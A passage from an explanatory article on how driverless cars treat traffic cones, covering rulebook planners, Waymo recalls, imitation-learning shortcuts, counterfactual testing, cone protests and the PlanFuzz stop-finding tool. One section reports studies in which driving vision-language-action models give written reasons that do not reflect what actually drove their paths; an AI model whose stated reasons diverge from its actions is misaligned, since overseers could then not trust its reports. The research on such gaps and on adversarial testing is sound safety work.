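Here *ρ* is the risk and *γ* the threshold. All paths with a risk below the threshold score zero on that rule, so the next rule decides between them. In the debris example, suppose the crash rule ranks above the cone rule and has a threshold of 30, which corresponds to a 1% chance of a crash. If staying carries a 0.5% chance of a crash, its risk is 15, below the threshold, so the cone rule keeps the car in its lane. At 2% or 50%, the risk is above the threshold, so the car crosses.

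Engineers must also decide how to measure the risk. If a crash has a cost of 3,000 and a 2% chance of happening, the average cost is 60. But the worst 1% of outcomes are all crashes, so the cost measured over those alone is 3,000. Both measures fit the method, but the second is fifty times as high. The 1% threshold also makes the car's behavior change abruptly, because a car that tolerates a 0.99% risk of a crash will cross the cones at 1.01%.

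Three papers from 2026 develop these methods further. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* again treats weighted sums and strict orders as special cases. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* covers planning with a strict order, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* covers real-time control.

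However, one fixed order may not suit every road. In a work zone, for example, following the cones has to rank above keeping between the painted lines. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving systems against several objectives, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and allows their order to change with the driving context. The orderings it provides are only reference baselines. The planner can change the order for a work zone only if perception has recognised the work zone, so an error there can give the car the wrong priorities as well as the wrong map of the scene.

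### The telephone pole

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car pulled over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, and hit a wooden utility pole. The car had no passengers and nobody was injured. Waymo recalled the software and map of 672 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur when four conditions held together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
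- The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Planners need an estimate like this because braking hard for a plastic bag can be more dangerous than hitting it. In a weighted sum, even a collision that is certain to happen adds little to the total if its damage score is low enough. If hitting the pole had a cost of 2 on the scale used for the debris, and stopping a little further along had a delay cost of 5, the planner would hit the pole. These figures are also invented, and Waymo entered "not reported" for the cause.

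The fault therefore involved perception and the map as well as the planner's response. Perception assigned the score, and the map lacked the edge that would have given the car a separate reason to keep away. The fourth condition may explain why the fault could go unnoticed, since a bin or a parked car beside the pole would have made the car avoid both.

Waymo corrected the software and the map. It installed the new software in all the affected vehicles between 29 May and 3 June, and all were using the new map by 6 June. The filing describes the software change as an improved response to poles and similar permanent objects. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024) reports more specifically that the change raised the damage score for telephone poles. It also reports that engineers installed the software at Waymo's premises instead of over the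 air, a detail the filing doesn't include.

Raising the damage score of cones would be a poor way to keep cars out of closed lanes, because the cars would also treat every stray cone as a serious obstacle.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, and FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 driving systems, which might slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

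Waymo did not give a cause in the filing, but a cost function can easily produce this behaviour. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for many hazards, such as potholes and small debris, because it reduces the harm from hitting them and avoids the danger of stopping in fast traffic. But deep water can carry away a slow car too, so slowing down for a flood is much less useful than stopping. A planner that uses the same cost curve for floods as for potholes would still slow down instead of stopping.

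Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo applied it to every affected vehicle the same day, and it needed no new driving rule. However, it relied on Waymo predicting where the water would be, and a car that met an unpredicted flood would still respond as before. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. It calls Waymo's earlier fix a software update, but the filing lists only the weather controls and map changes.

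It is unclear whether a final remedy followed. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), described the remedy as under development and required Waymo to submit an amended report once it could describe the remedy. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned the weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on more software safeguards, but no completed remedy.

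Waymo cars have also made the opposite error. FOX 7 Austin reports that a Waymo car blocked traffic at water in Austin in early May. Witnesses said drivers in the next lane crossed the water without trouble. On 18 November, CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported one car blocking a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo suspended the service that day.

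These stoppages don't show that Waymo had changed the rule, because the recall concerned faster roads and the cars may always have stopped for water on slower streets. Stopping in Austin wasn't necessarily wrong just because other drivers got through, since the car may have had no good way to judge the depth. A higher cost for entering water would prevent some cases like the one in San Antonio but cause more stoppages like the one in Austin, unless the car could also estimate depth better.

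### Strengths and gaps of written rules

The main advantage of written rules is that people can read and test them one by one. To test the rule about cones on the pavement, an engineer can simulate a hundred such cones and check that the car keeps to the centre of its lane each time. After a crash, the engineer can compare the costs of the chosen and rejected paths to see which rule determined the choice. Wongpiromsarn makes a similar case for rulebooks, in which every preference between two paths traces back to specific rules and their ranks. Rules that a model infers from data are much harder to inspect this way.

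Testing the rules separately doesn't show what happens when they conflict. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and they estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Fifteen rules make 105 pairs that might conflict, and 200 make 19,900. They suggest sorting the 200 into about a dozen ranked groups, which settles most of those conflicts in advance, but only if the ranking is right in every situation. They consider every priority below human safety open to debate, and want the priorities that concern safety and liability to be set by regulation after public discussion.

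Some real recalls have involved such ranking errors. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes an update to stop its software from prioritizing staying out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, and that NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed. According to NHTSA, the remedy for the freeway recall included ranking construction zones more appropriately against other freeway hazards.

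Other conflicts come from situations that nobody listed. A rule to stop when an officer signals can conflict with a rule to go when the intersection is clear if a passing vehicle hides the officer. Engineers can add a rule for that case, but Censi and colleagues warn that this can upset the existing order. A new rule is sure to preserve every earlier preference only if it has the lowest priority, because it then only breaks ties. A rule to disregard lone cones would have to rank above the rule that makes the car wait for them to have any effect. It could then also reverse decisions that the car previously got right at real closures.

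## How a car can learn from data to ignore cones

A car can also learn to ignore cones without anyone writing a rule about them. In a learned planner or an end-to-end system, the response to cones comes from training, so it depends on what driving the developers recorded, how they score the model's errors, and what else tends to appear alongside cones. It isn't publicly known whether any company's cars have learned to ignore cones, but researchers have documented the same kind of failure with other objects.

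### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and train a model to do what those people did. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded moment as a question with a known answer. For example *i*, the input *x*ᵢ is the sensor and map data, and the answer *a*ᵢ is the path the human then drove. The model computes its own path *π*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), where *θ* stands for all its adjustable numbers. Training looks for the *θ* with the lowest average loss:

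*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *ℓ*(*π*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), *a*ᵢ)

Here *ℓ* measures how far the model's path is from the recorded one, and every example counts equally. The formula has no term for closures or the workers behind them, so using the cones lowers the loss only if it brings the model's paths closer to the recorded ones.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters with cones. In 9,900 of them the driver carried on, because the cones stood on the pavement or closed some other lane. In the other 100 the cones closed the driver's own lane, and the driver merged. The loss for each encounter is 0 if the model does what the driver did and 1 if it doesn't. A policy (a way of choosing a path from the input) that ignores cones then matches the drivers 99% of the time and has an average loss of 0.01.

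Learning to handle all 100 closures could reduce the average loss on cone encounters by only 0.01. If those encounters make up one in a thousand recorded examples, the reduction across the whole dataset is 0.00001. An improvement in ordinary lane keeping that corrects one example in 10,000 lowers the loss ten times as much. A large model may still learn the closures, since it has room for rare patterns, but developers who watch only the average loss will hardly notice whether it has.

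Unusual scenes also make up a small share of real driving data. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how Waymo built a public dataset of rare driving scenes. An automatic search of 6.4 million miles of driving logs kept 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers then rejected most of that, leaving about 0.03% of the total. Construction is one of the dataset's eleven categories.

### Giving closures more weight

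Engineers can count each closure 99 times, so that the closures and the harmless encounters have the same total weight. The policy that ignores cones then has a weighted loss of 0.5, which nobody would overlook. The cost appears in scenes that the model can't tell apart. Suppose it can sort the 10,000 encounters into three groups but can't distinguish the scenes within a group:

| Scene | Closures | Harmless | Equal weights | Closures count 99 times |
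|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full taper across the lane | 60 | 0 | Merges | Merges |
| One or two cones at the lane's edge | 40 | 960 | Ignores cones | Stops or merges |
| Cones on the pavement | 0 | 8,940 | Ignores cones | Ignores cones |

With equal weights, the model makes 40 errors if it ignores the cones at the lane's edge and 960 if it reacts to them, so it ignores them and misses 40 closures. With the extra weight, the 40 missed closures count as 3,960 errors, so the model reacts. It then catches every closure but stops or merges needlessly 960 times, or 24 times for each closure it used to miss.

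If closures have weight *w*, reacting gives the lower loss whenever the chance of a closure is above 1/(1 + *w*). The threshold is 50% with equal weights and 1% with a weight of 99. The weight has the same effect as the cone penalty in a written planner, but nobody can look it up in the finished model. Only information that separates the 40 closures from the 960 harmless scenes, such as a legible sign, would reduce both errors at once.

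If *ℓ* is the squared distance and the model outputs a single path, the loss is lowest when that path is the average of the recorded paths. In the middle group, 4% of drivers moved 12 feet sideways, so the model would move the car about half a foot. With a weight of 24, it would move the car 6 feet, leaving it straddling the lane line, which no driver did. Developers can avoid this by having the model give probabilities for several paths. For instance, one version of the planner in *WZPlanner* outputs two possible centre lines, each with a confidence score.

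### Rewards and ratings

In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for what happens. Training adjusts it to increase the expected total:

*J*(*θ*) = E[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*ₜ]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many simulated drives. Engineers can simulate as many closures as they like, so the rarity of real closures is no longer the problem, but what the model learns about cones now depends on the reward and on what the simulator puts behind the cones.

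Suppose a model loses 1 point for each second of delay and 100 points for hitting a person or vehicle, but none for hitting a cone. Merging at a closure takes six seconds, so it loses 6 points. If driving through leads to a collision in one simulated closure out of 50, it loses 2 points on average, so the model learns to drive through. If crossing the cone line loses another 10 points, driving through loses 12 on average, and the model learns to merge instead. If the developers leave the closed lanes in the simulator empty, there are no people or vehicles to hit, so only the penalty for crossing the cone line teaches the model to merge.

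Developers can also train on human ratings of driving. For Waymo's dataset, Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to compare three possible five-second paths for each scene. Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when a path had several faults.

Under these rules, entering a closed lane might lose 4 points for being unsafe and illegal, and stopping for a stray cone might lose 2 for needless braking and inefficiency. A model trained to maximise its expected rating would react to cones only if the chance of a closure was above one in three, so it would ignore the cones at the lane's edge, where the chance is 4%. The raters may know whether the lane was closed, because they can watch how the scene develops, but the model has to choose before then.

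The dataset's scoring formula is also lenient towards errors at closures. A new path gets the score *s* of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Further away, the score shrinks:

score = *s* × 0.1ᵐ, with *m* = max(*d* − 1, 0)

Here *d* is the distance from the rated path divided by the tolerance, measured along the road or to the side, whichever gives the larger result. For a rated path that starts at 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance five seconds ahead is 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres to the side. The final score uses the best match among the three rated paths and averages the results at three and five seconds. It never falls below 4 out of 10, even for a model that drives straight down the closed lane. The 1.8-metre tolerance is half the width of a 12-foot lane, so a path that clips the cones can get full marks if it is close enough to one that clears them.

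### Misleading cues

Weights, rewards and ratings change how much a closure counts in training, but they don't control which part of the scene the model uses to recognise it. Suppose a car ahead merged first in 90 of the 100 closures. A model that copies the car ahead handles those 90 correctly without using the cones. It also does well on held-out recordings, because most of those contain a car ahead too, but it drives into the closed lane when the road is empty.

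De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this failure causal misidentification in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. A policy trained to copy an expert fails because it has learned the wrong cause of the expert's actions. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. It fails on the road because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when it brakes. A model trained on images without the dashboard has to predict braking from the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

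To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings with almost no error. When the networks had to act on their own, the one with the extra information needed far more demonstrations to match the other, or never did, and in Pong it played worse even though it had predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

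They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved the model's predictions of recorded driving, but when the model drove the car, it had about twice as many collisions than without them (6.49 against 3.38) and needed more than twice as many interventions.

More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, because the cues appear together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs. With *n* cues there are 2ⁿ subsets, so three cues (the cones, the car ahead and the car's own speed) give eight. They found the right subset either by letting the network act with different subsets and comparing the results, or by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the network's choices differed most between subsets. For cones, such a situation would be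 a closure with no car ahead.

Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale had run into a similar problem a year earlier. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), they trained a planner on about 60 days of continuous human driving and found that imitation alone wasn't enough. One fault was that the model could extrapolate from its own past motion. Human drivers are already slowing as they near a stop sign, so a model can learn to stop only if it is already slowing, and then never stop when it drives by itself. They removed the motion history from half of the training examples, which forced the model to use other information.

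The researchers also added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the full model collided about 10% of the time, while the models without all of these changes collided about half the time. Yet the plain imitation model's predicted paths were closer to recorded human ones, so choosing a planner by that measure would have meant choosing the one that drove worse.

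Bansal and colleagues' planner received a map, traffic lights, speed limits, the route, and boxes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They list no layer for cones. A planner limited to those inputs could learn about a closure only indirectly, for example from how other cars moved.

Later research still found planners using the car's own motion as a shortcut. Many end-to-end planners are tested on nuScenes, a public dataset with a lot of straightforward driving. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding that removing all perception input left the usual scores almost unchanged. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) calls this driving "by inertia" and warns that it fails in unusual scenes, where the right action doesn't follow from the car's past motion. A lane closure on a straight road is one such scene.

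Newer benchmarks try to exclude the shortcut. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that one drops scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed constant. It also reports that a planner without perception did well on nuScenes but failed on Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark with less straight driving.

Human ratings don't guarantee that a model learns the right cue either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models learned people's preferences from comparisons between pairs of movements. The models picked up the wrong causes even with many comparisons.

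### End-to-end models in rare scenes

Much recent work tries to make up for the shortage of rare examples with broad knowledge or a huge amount of data. Waymo's research model EMMA, described in *EMMA* (2024), builds on Google's Gemini and turns camera data directly into paths, objects and road layout, all written as text. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) claims that models trained on millions of hours of fleet driving respond appropriately to construction zones without explicit programming.

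A hundred times as much driving data would help by including about 10,000 closures instead of 100, with far more variety. But it would also include 990,000 harmless encounters, so a policy that ignored cones would still match human drivers in 99% of encounters.

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes end-to-end models trained by imitation as brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where examples are sparse. NVIDIA's own vision-language-action model takes in images and text, writes a short reason for its decision, such as a stopped truck in the lane, and then computes a path. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on challenging cases than a version that outputs only paths, and 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation. These are relative gains on difficult driving in general, so they are little help in estimating how often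 the model would enter a closed lane.

Results on Waymo's rare scenes also combine all the categories. Of the published methods that Xu and colleagues discuss, Poutine scores highest, at 7.99 out of 10, and the others score between 7.54 and 7.78. Poutine's developers used the human rating score as the reward in reinforcement learning. AutoVLA's developers rewarded closeness to the recorded path, and their model scores 7.56, although the two models also differ in their training data. Across 19 submissions, closeness to the recorded path matched human ratings only roughly. One model had among the smallest distance errors but a much lower rating than most.

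Models do worse when they are tested on work zones alone. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* evaluates six models on the ROADWork images and counts a scenario as failed if more than half of its cases stray too far from the reference path. Failure rates range from 70% for GPT-4o to 82% for SimLingo, a driving model. The deviation limits are set in pixels, so some of the failures may be harmless, and newer general-purpose models may do better than GPT-4o. The proposed remedy is partly a return to written rules. It turns past failures into short pieces of planning code, then retrieves and runs the code from similar cases when the car meets a new work zone.

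In *WZPlanner*'s closed-loop simulation, where the car's own choices determine what happens next, the models had to drive 211 work-zone routes:

| Model | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes driven successfully | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and lidar | 64.4 | 34.3% | 47 |
| BF++, camera | 63.0 | 31.3% | 45 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 37.4% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 1.5% | about 244 |

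BF++, the planner introduced in the paper, had the highest driving scores, but SimLingo succeeded on more routes, and no model succeeded on even two in five. Both versions of BF++, including the one labelled "camera", also have a written rule that uses a separate lidar to limit speed according to the stopping distance. This may account for some of the difference in collisions.

BF++ performed much worse in unfamiliar towns. The camera version's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for work-zone boundaries was 0.715 in towns from its training data and 0.174 in four towns it hadn't trained on.

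Dataset builders now deliberately collect rare scenes. Work zones make up a large share of the 20,000 clips in *nuReasoning* (2026), which human experts checked for events that require a real change in driving. Training on such a collection has a similar effect to giving closures more weight. If most of the cones in it close a lane, a model may learn that cones usually close lanes, and stop for harmless ones on ordinary streets.

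### Finding a rule that nobody wrote

Engineers can test how a learned model treats cones by changing only the cones in a recorded scene, running the model again and measuring how far the path moves. Bansal and colleagues ran an early version of this test on 20 scenes with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles. Their final model responded correctly in every scene.

Suppose a tester collects 100 recorded closures in which a car ahead merged, and produces three edited versions of each (the results are invented):

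| Scene | Model merges |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 95 times |
| Cones erased, car ahead kept | 93 times |
| Car ahead erased, cones kept | 20 times |
| Both erased | 3 times |

This model follows the car ahead and mostly ignores the cones, although a tester who saw only its 95% success rate on the unedited scenes might think it was responding to them. The tester needs all the versions of each scene. If the model merged 90 times in both the second and third rows, either cue would be enough to make it merge, and a tester who erased only the cones would wrongly conclude that they had no effect.

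Other edits can show what other rules the car has learned. If the tester moves the whole taper onto the pavement and the car still merges, the car is reacting to cones wherever they stand. If the tester removes one cone from the middle of the line and the car drives through the gap, its learned rule depends on an unbroken line. Passing such tests could also become a condition for approving a release.

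A path may also shift because the edited image looks slightly odd, so the tester should make a control edit that ought to have no effect, such as recolouring a parked car. The effect of the cones is then:

*Δ* = *D*(*a*′, *a*) − *D*(*a*″, *a*)

Here *a* is the original path, *a*′ the path after the cone edit and *a*″ the path after the control edit. *D* is the average distance between matching points on two paths. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, use this subtraction for edits to a model's written reasoning. They also blank out the cameras to measure how far each model's path moves without them, which gives a scale for judging the smaller shifts.

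To erase an object convincingly, Manalu and colleagues outlined it in every frame and camera view where it appeared, and corrected the outlines by hand. They chose an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, because the red glow of a tail light can reveal that a car was there. They then discarded scenes with visible traces. Adding objects is harder. In *TrafficImag* (2026), the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of attempts to remove a vehicle but only 76.7% of attempts to insert one, since an inserted vehicle needs the right position, size, lighting and contact with the ground. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that an edit can fail unnoticed, for example by also changing the road layout. On a car with lidar, the tester would also have to edit the lidar data to match.

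The tester also has to decide how the car should respond. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines three useful categories of object. An object is active if removing it would change what the car does, dormant if it doesn't affect the car now but could within half a second, and a distractor otherwise. In a work zone, the cones of a taper across the car's lane are active, a worker at the kerb who might step out is dormant, and a cone well back on the pavement is a distractor. Chembu and colleagues used a language model to sort the objects in each scene, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the resulting 3,189 scene descriptions.

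Published editing tests have mostly used objects other than cones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs, and *SparseWAM* removes the car ahead, inserts pedestrians or changes the weather and light. The method should also work for cones, but editing a taper takes a dozen consistent edits instead of the single edit needed for a stop sign.

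### Stated reasons and actual causes

Models such as Alpamayo output a planned path along with a written reason for it. The evidence so far is against relying on these reasons to find out whether a car uses the cones, although reading them seems easier than other methods. The text might say that the car is merging because of the cones even if the cones did not affect the path.

Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models by changing their written reasoning while keeping the images the same. For example, if a model planned to steer left around a truck, they might change "left" to "right" in its text. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had, on average, 15.7% of the effect on the path that blanking the cameras had, while changing the text's meaning had 3.3%. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the meaning, but even a rewritten decision had only 19.5% of the effect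 of blanking the cameras.

They also checked whether each model's path matched the direction stated in its text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Since changing the text had little effect, the two probably agree because both follow from the same images, not because one causes the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. That comparison may be too harsh, because it uses the side on which the path ends, and on a bend the road's curve could easily outweigh a small move around an obstacle. In one mismatch, at a work zone, the model's stated reason was to move right to clear construction barricades, but Manalu and colleagues list it as a case where the explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached its action.

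Erasing the object that a model had named stopped the new text from mentioning it, so the model's stated reasons depend on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. An engineer who erased the cones and read only the text could conclude that the model had responded correctly even if its path had barely changed.

Some results suggest a closer link between a model's stated reasons and its driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its path moved 5.3 times as much when its stated reason changed as when it didn't. A changed reason could therefore serve as a warning sign while the car is driving. But a strong disturbance might alter the reason and the path separately, so the result doesn't show that the reason controls the path.

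Other tests of several models also find a mismatch between what the models say and how they drive. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which objects mattered in a scene and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The models that answered well were not reliably the ones that predicted good paths. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) states its main finding in its title.

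Training can narrow the gap between a model's stated reasons and its actions. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning made Alpamayo-R1's reasons and actions 37% more consistent. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) finds that the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't fit their actions, and that training for consistency increased path error by about 5%. A model whose reasons match its actions can still be wrong about cones. For example, it could output "keeping lane, no obstruction ahead" and then drive through a taper of cones.

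## Cones placed to stop the car, and the danger of a rule that ignores them

Anyone with a cone can stop a car that reliably obeys cones, whether engineers wrote that response or the car learned it. In 2023 an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel used cones to protest against the driverless taxis of Waymo and Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one protest in which two masked people ran into a busy street and set a cone on the bonnet of an empty car. The car's side lights flashed orange, and it stayed there while they left on e-bikes. The group had done this dozens of times over a few months. According to Kerr (2023), in *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, its ground rules were to avoid bus routes and cars with passengers.

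The group publicised the tactic in July, shortly before state regulators were due to vote on letting both companies run their taxi services around the clock. In a video quoted in Taylor's *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with one* (2023), it argued that the cars block buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic. It also objected to the cars' cameras, and an organiser told Kerr that residents had become "unwilling beta testers". Better software would not have met all of these objections. In Thubron's *San Francisco protestors are disabling autonomous vehicles using traffic cones*, an organiser complained that even safe driverless cars need wide roads and wear down their tyres. The regulators approved the expansion in August by three votes to one.

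Cruise replied that obstructing its cars could cause congestion and disrupted services such as free rides for late-night workers, though it also told Taylor that the protests had little effect on its fleet. Waymo told Stumpf that the group misunderstood how the cars work, that placing the cones was vandalism, and that it would notify the police (*Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, 2023).

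### Why the cars stopped

KQED reports that neither company responded when reporters asked why a cone disables the cars. Journalists have offered several explanations without citing either company. Kerr reports that the cone confuses the car's sensors. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, writes that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass.

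The people around the car may also have made it stop. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* reports that Waymo cars stop when they detect a person close by. That could explain why a car stopped, but not why it stayed put after the activists had cycled away. Perhaps it could not restart without help, since Thubron relays a report that technical staff must reset a disabled car.

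Which fix could work depends on why the car stopped. If the cone covers a sensor, a rule that makes the planner ignore the cone won't remove the blind spot. If the software mistakes the cone for roadworks, engineers could have the software check whether the cone is on the road or moving with the car. If the car has stopped for a person, changing how it handles cones won't help.

No known account describes either company later changing how its cars respond to a cone on the bonnet. Events in Denver in 2026 suggest that cones on the road can still hold a Waymo car in place. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that a man repeatedly stopped his own car in front of Waymo vehicles, put cones around them and threw eggs. According to the police report, he used the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante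 Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that the cars are programmed to treat cones as marking no-go zones. But the man's own car may have been enough to stop them, and cones around a car are a different problem from a cone on its bonnet. Publicly, Waymo has treated the incidents as a police matter. It sought charges over seven of them, but prosecutors declined because the eggs had done no lasting damage.

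### Searching for needless stops

A car's planning software can also stop it for objects that aren't in its way. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) presented PlanFuzz, a tool to find such stops before someone exploits them. They assumed an attacker who can't tamper with the car and can only add ordinary objects to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another vehicle.

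PlanFuzz needs a definition of a needless stop, because stopping is often correct. Wan and colleagues wrote a set of conditions that they call planning invariants. Each one specifies a driving situation, limits on where the added objects may be and how they may move, and what the car should keep doing. For example, if the car is following its lane and every added object stands still outside the lane, the car should keep driving. They based the limits on driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook. A stop for an object directly in front of the car doesn't break any of these conditions, so PlanFuzz wouldn't report a stop for a cone on the bonnet as a fault.

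PlanFuzz takes a recorded scene, adds random objects and moves any that break the limits to the nearest permitted position. It then runs the planner and measures how close it came to a decision to stop. For example, if the planner stops whenever the free width is less than the car needs, a scene with 20 centimetres to spare is closer to a stop than one with 60. The tool keeps the closest scenes, alters and recombines their objects, and repeats the process until the planner stops or the search makes no more progress. The planner receives the exact position and size of every object, so perception errors can't cause a stop.

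Wan and colleagues tested versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and one version of Autoware, another open-source system. They covered eight situations, including lane changes, intersections and parking. PlanFuzz found nine weaknesses, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from ever making a necessary lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find a weakness. Without the measure of closeness, it took about four and a half times as long. A general-purpose bug-finding tool found none of the nine in 24 hours.

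In one simulation, a car running Autoware stopped in a clear lane because of boxes beside the road and was still there about 30 minutes later. The team also drove a real car past roadside objects in a car park and fed the sensor recording to Autoware, whose planner returned a decision to stop in every frame.

These results can't explain the San Francisco protests, because Wan and colleagues didn't test Waymo's or Cruise's software. They do support a more general point Wan made to KQED, that developers make cars as cautious as possible because a safety violation would be so serious, and the cars may then fail to drive normally when it is safe. PlanFuzz can confirm that a planner has weaknesses but can't prove that it has none.

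Only one of the nine weaknesses looked like a programming mistake, which a patch could correct. The other eight came from cautious settings or guesses. In some cases the planner kept a fixed safety margin from roadside objects, so it treated an empty lane as too narrow. In others it misjudged what a pedestrian or another vehicle was about to do, or treated a parked bicycle as traffic waiting its turn.

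Cutting the margins everywhere would reduce these stops, but the car could then pass too close to something at speed. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink when the car is moving slowly, and software that recognises suspicious arrangements of roadside objects, but they left both ideas to future work. A smaller margin is safer than a rule to ignore boxes because the planner would still take the box into account.

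The tool relies on human-written source code. For learned planners, Wan and colleagues expect it could use gradients instead, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A tester could also apply the same conditions when editing recorded scenes to test a learned model.

### Four possible fixes

A rule to ignore a cone on the bonnet would defeat the 2023 protest, provided the cone didn't block a sensor. But the car could then hit the person who put the cone there if they were still in front of it, too low or too close for the sensors to detect. Fortune (2024) reports that officials suspended Cruise's licence in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. No cone was involved, but the accident shows how much harm a car can do by moving with a person against it.

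The cone may also be there for a good reason. According to Taylor, San Francisco's fire chief complained in 2023 that driverless cars had run over hoses and entered active fire scenes. A firefighter might put a cone on the bonnet to hold such a car in place, and the car should then stay where it is.

**Ignoring single cones** would let the car pass most stray cones. But the car would also ignore a cone that is all that remains of a closure, or one that a crew has placed to mark a small hazard such as an open manhole. Kerr reports that in August 2023 a driverless car in San Francisco drove into a construction site and sank into wet cement. She doesn't mention any cones, but a crew could easily mark a small patch of fresh concrete with just one. The rule also wouldn't have freed the cars in Denver, where the man used several cones.

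**Ignoring cones that aren't on the map** would catch pranks with any number of cones, because pranks aren't announced in advance. But cars would also ignore cones that police put out at a crash or a burst water main, which would be missing from the map for the same reason. The rule would therefore fail where emergency crews most need drivers to obey cones. KQED reports that San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 cases in six months of driverless cars getting in the way of rescue operations, and that some of the cars had driven through yellow emergency tape.

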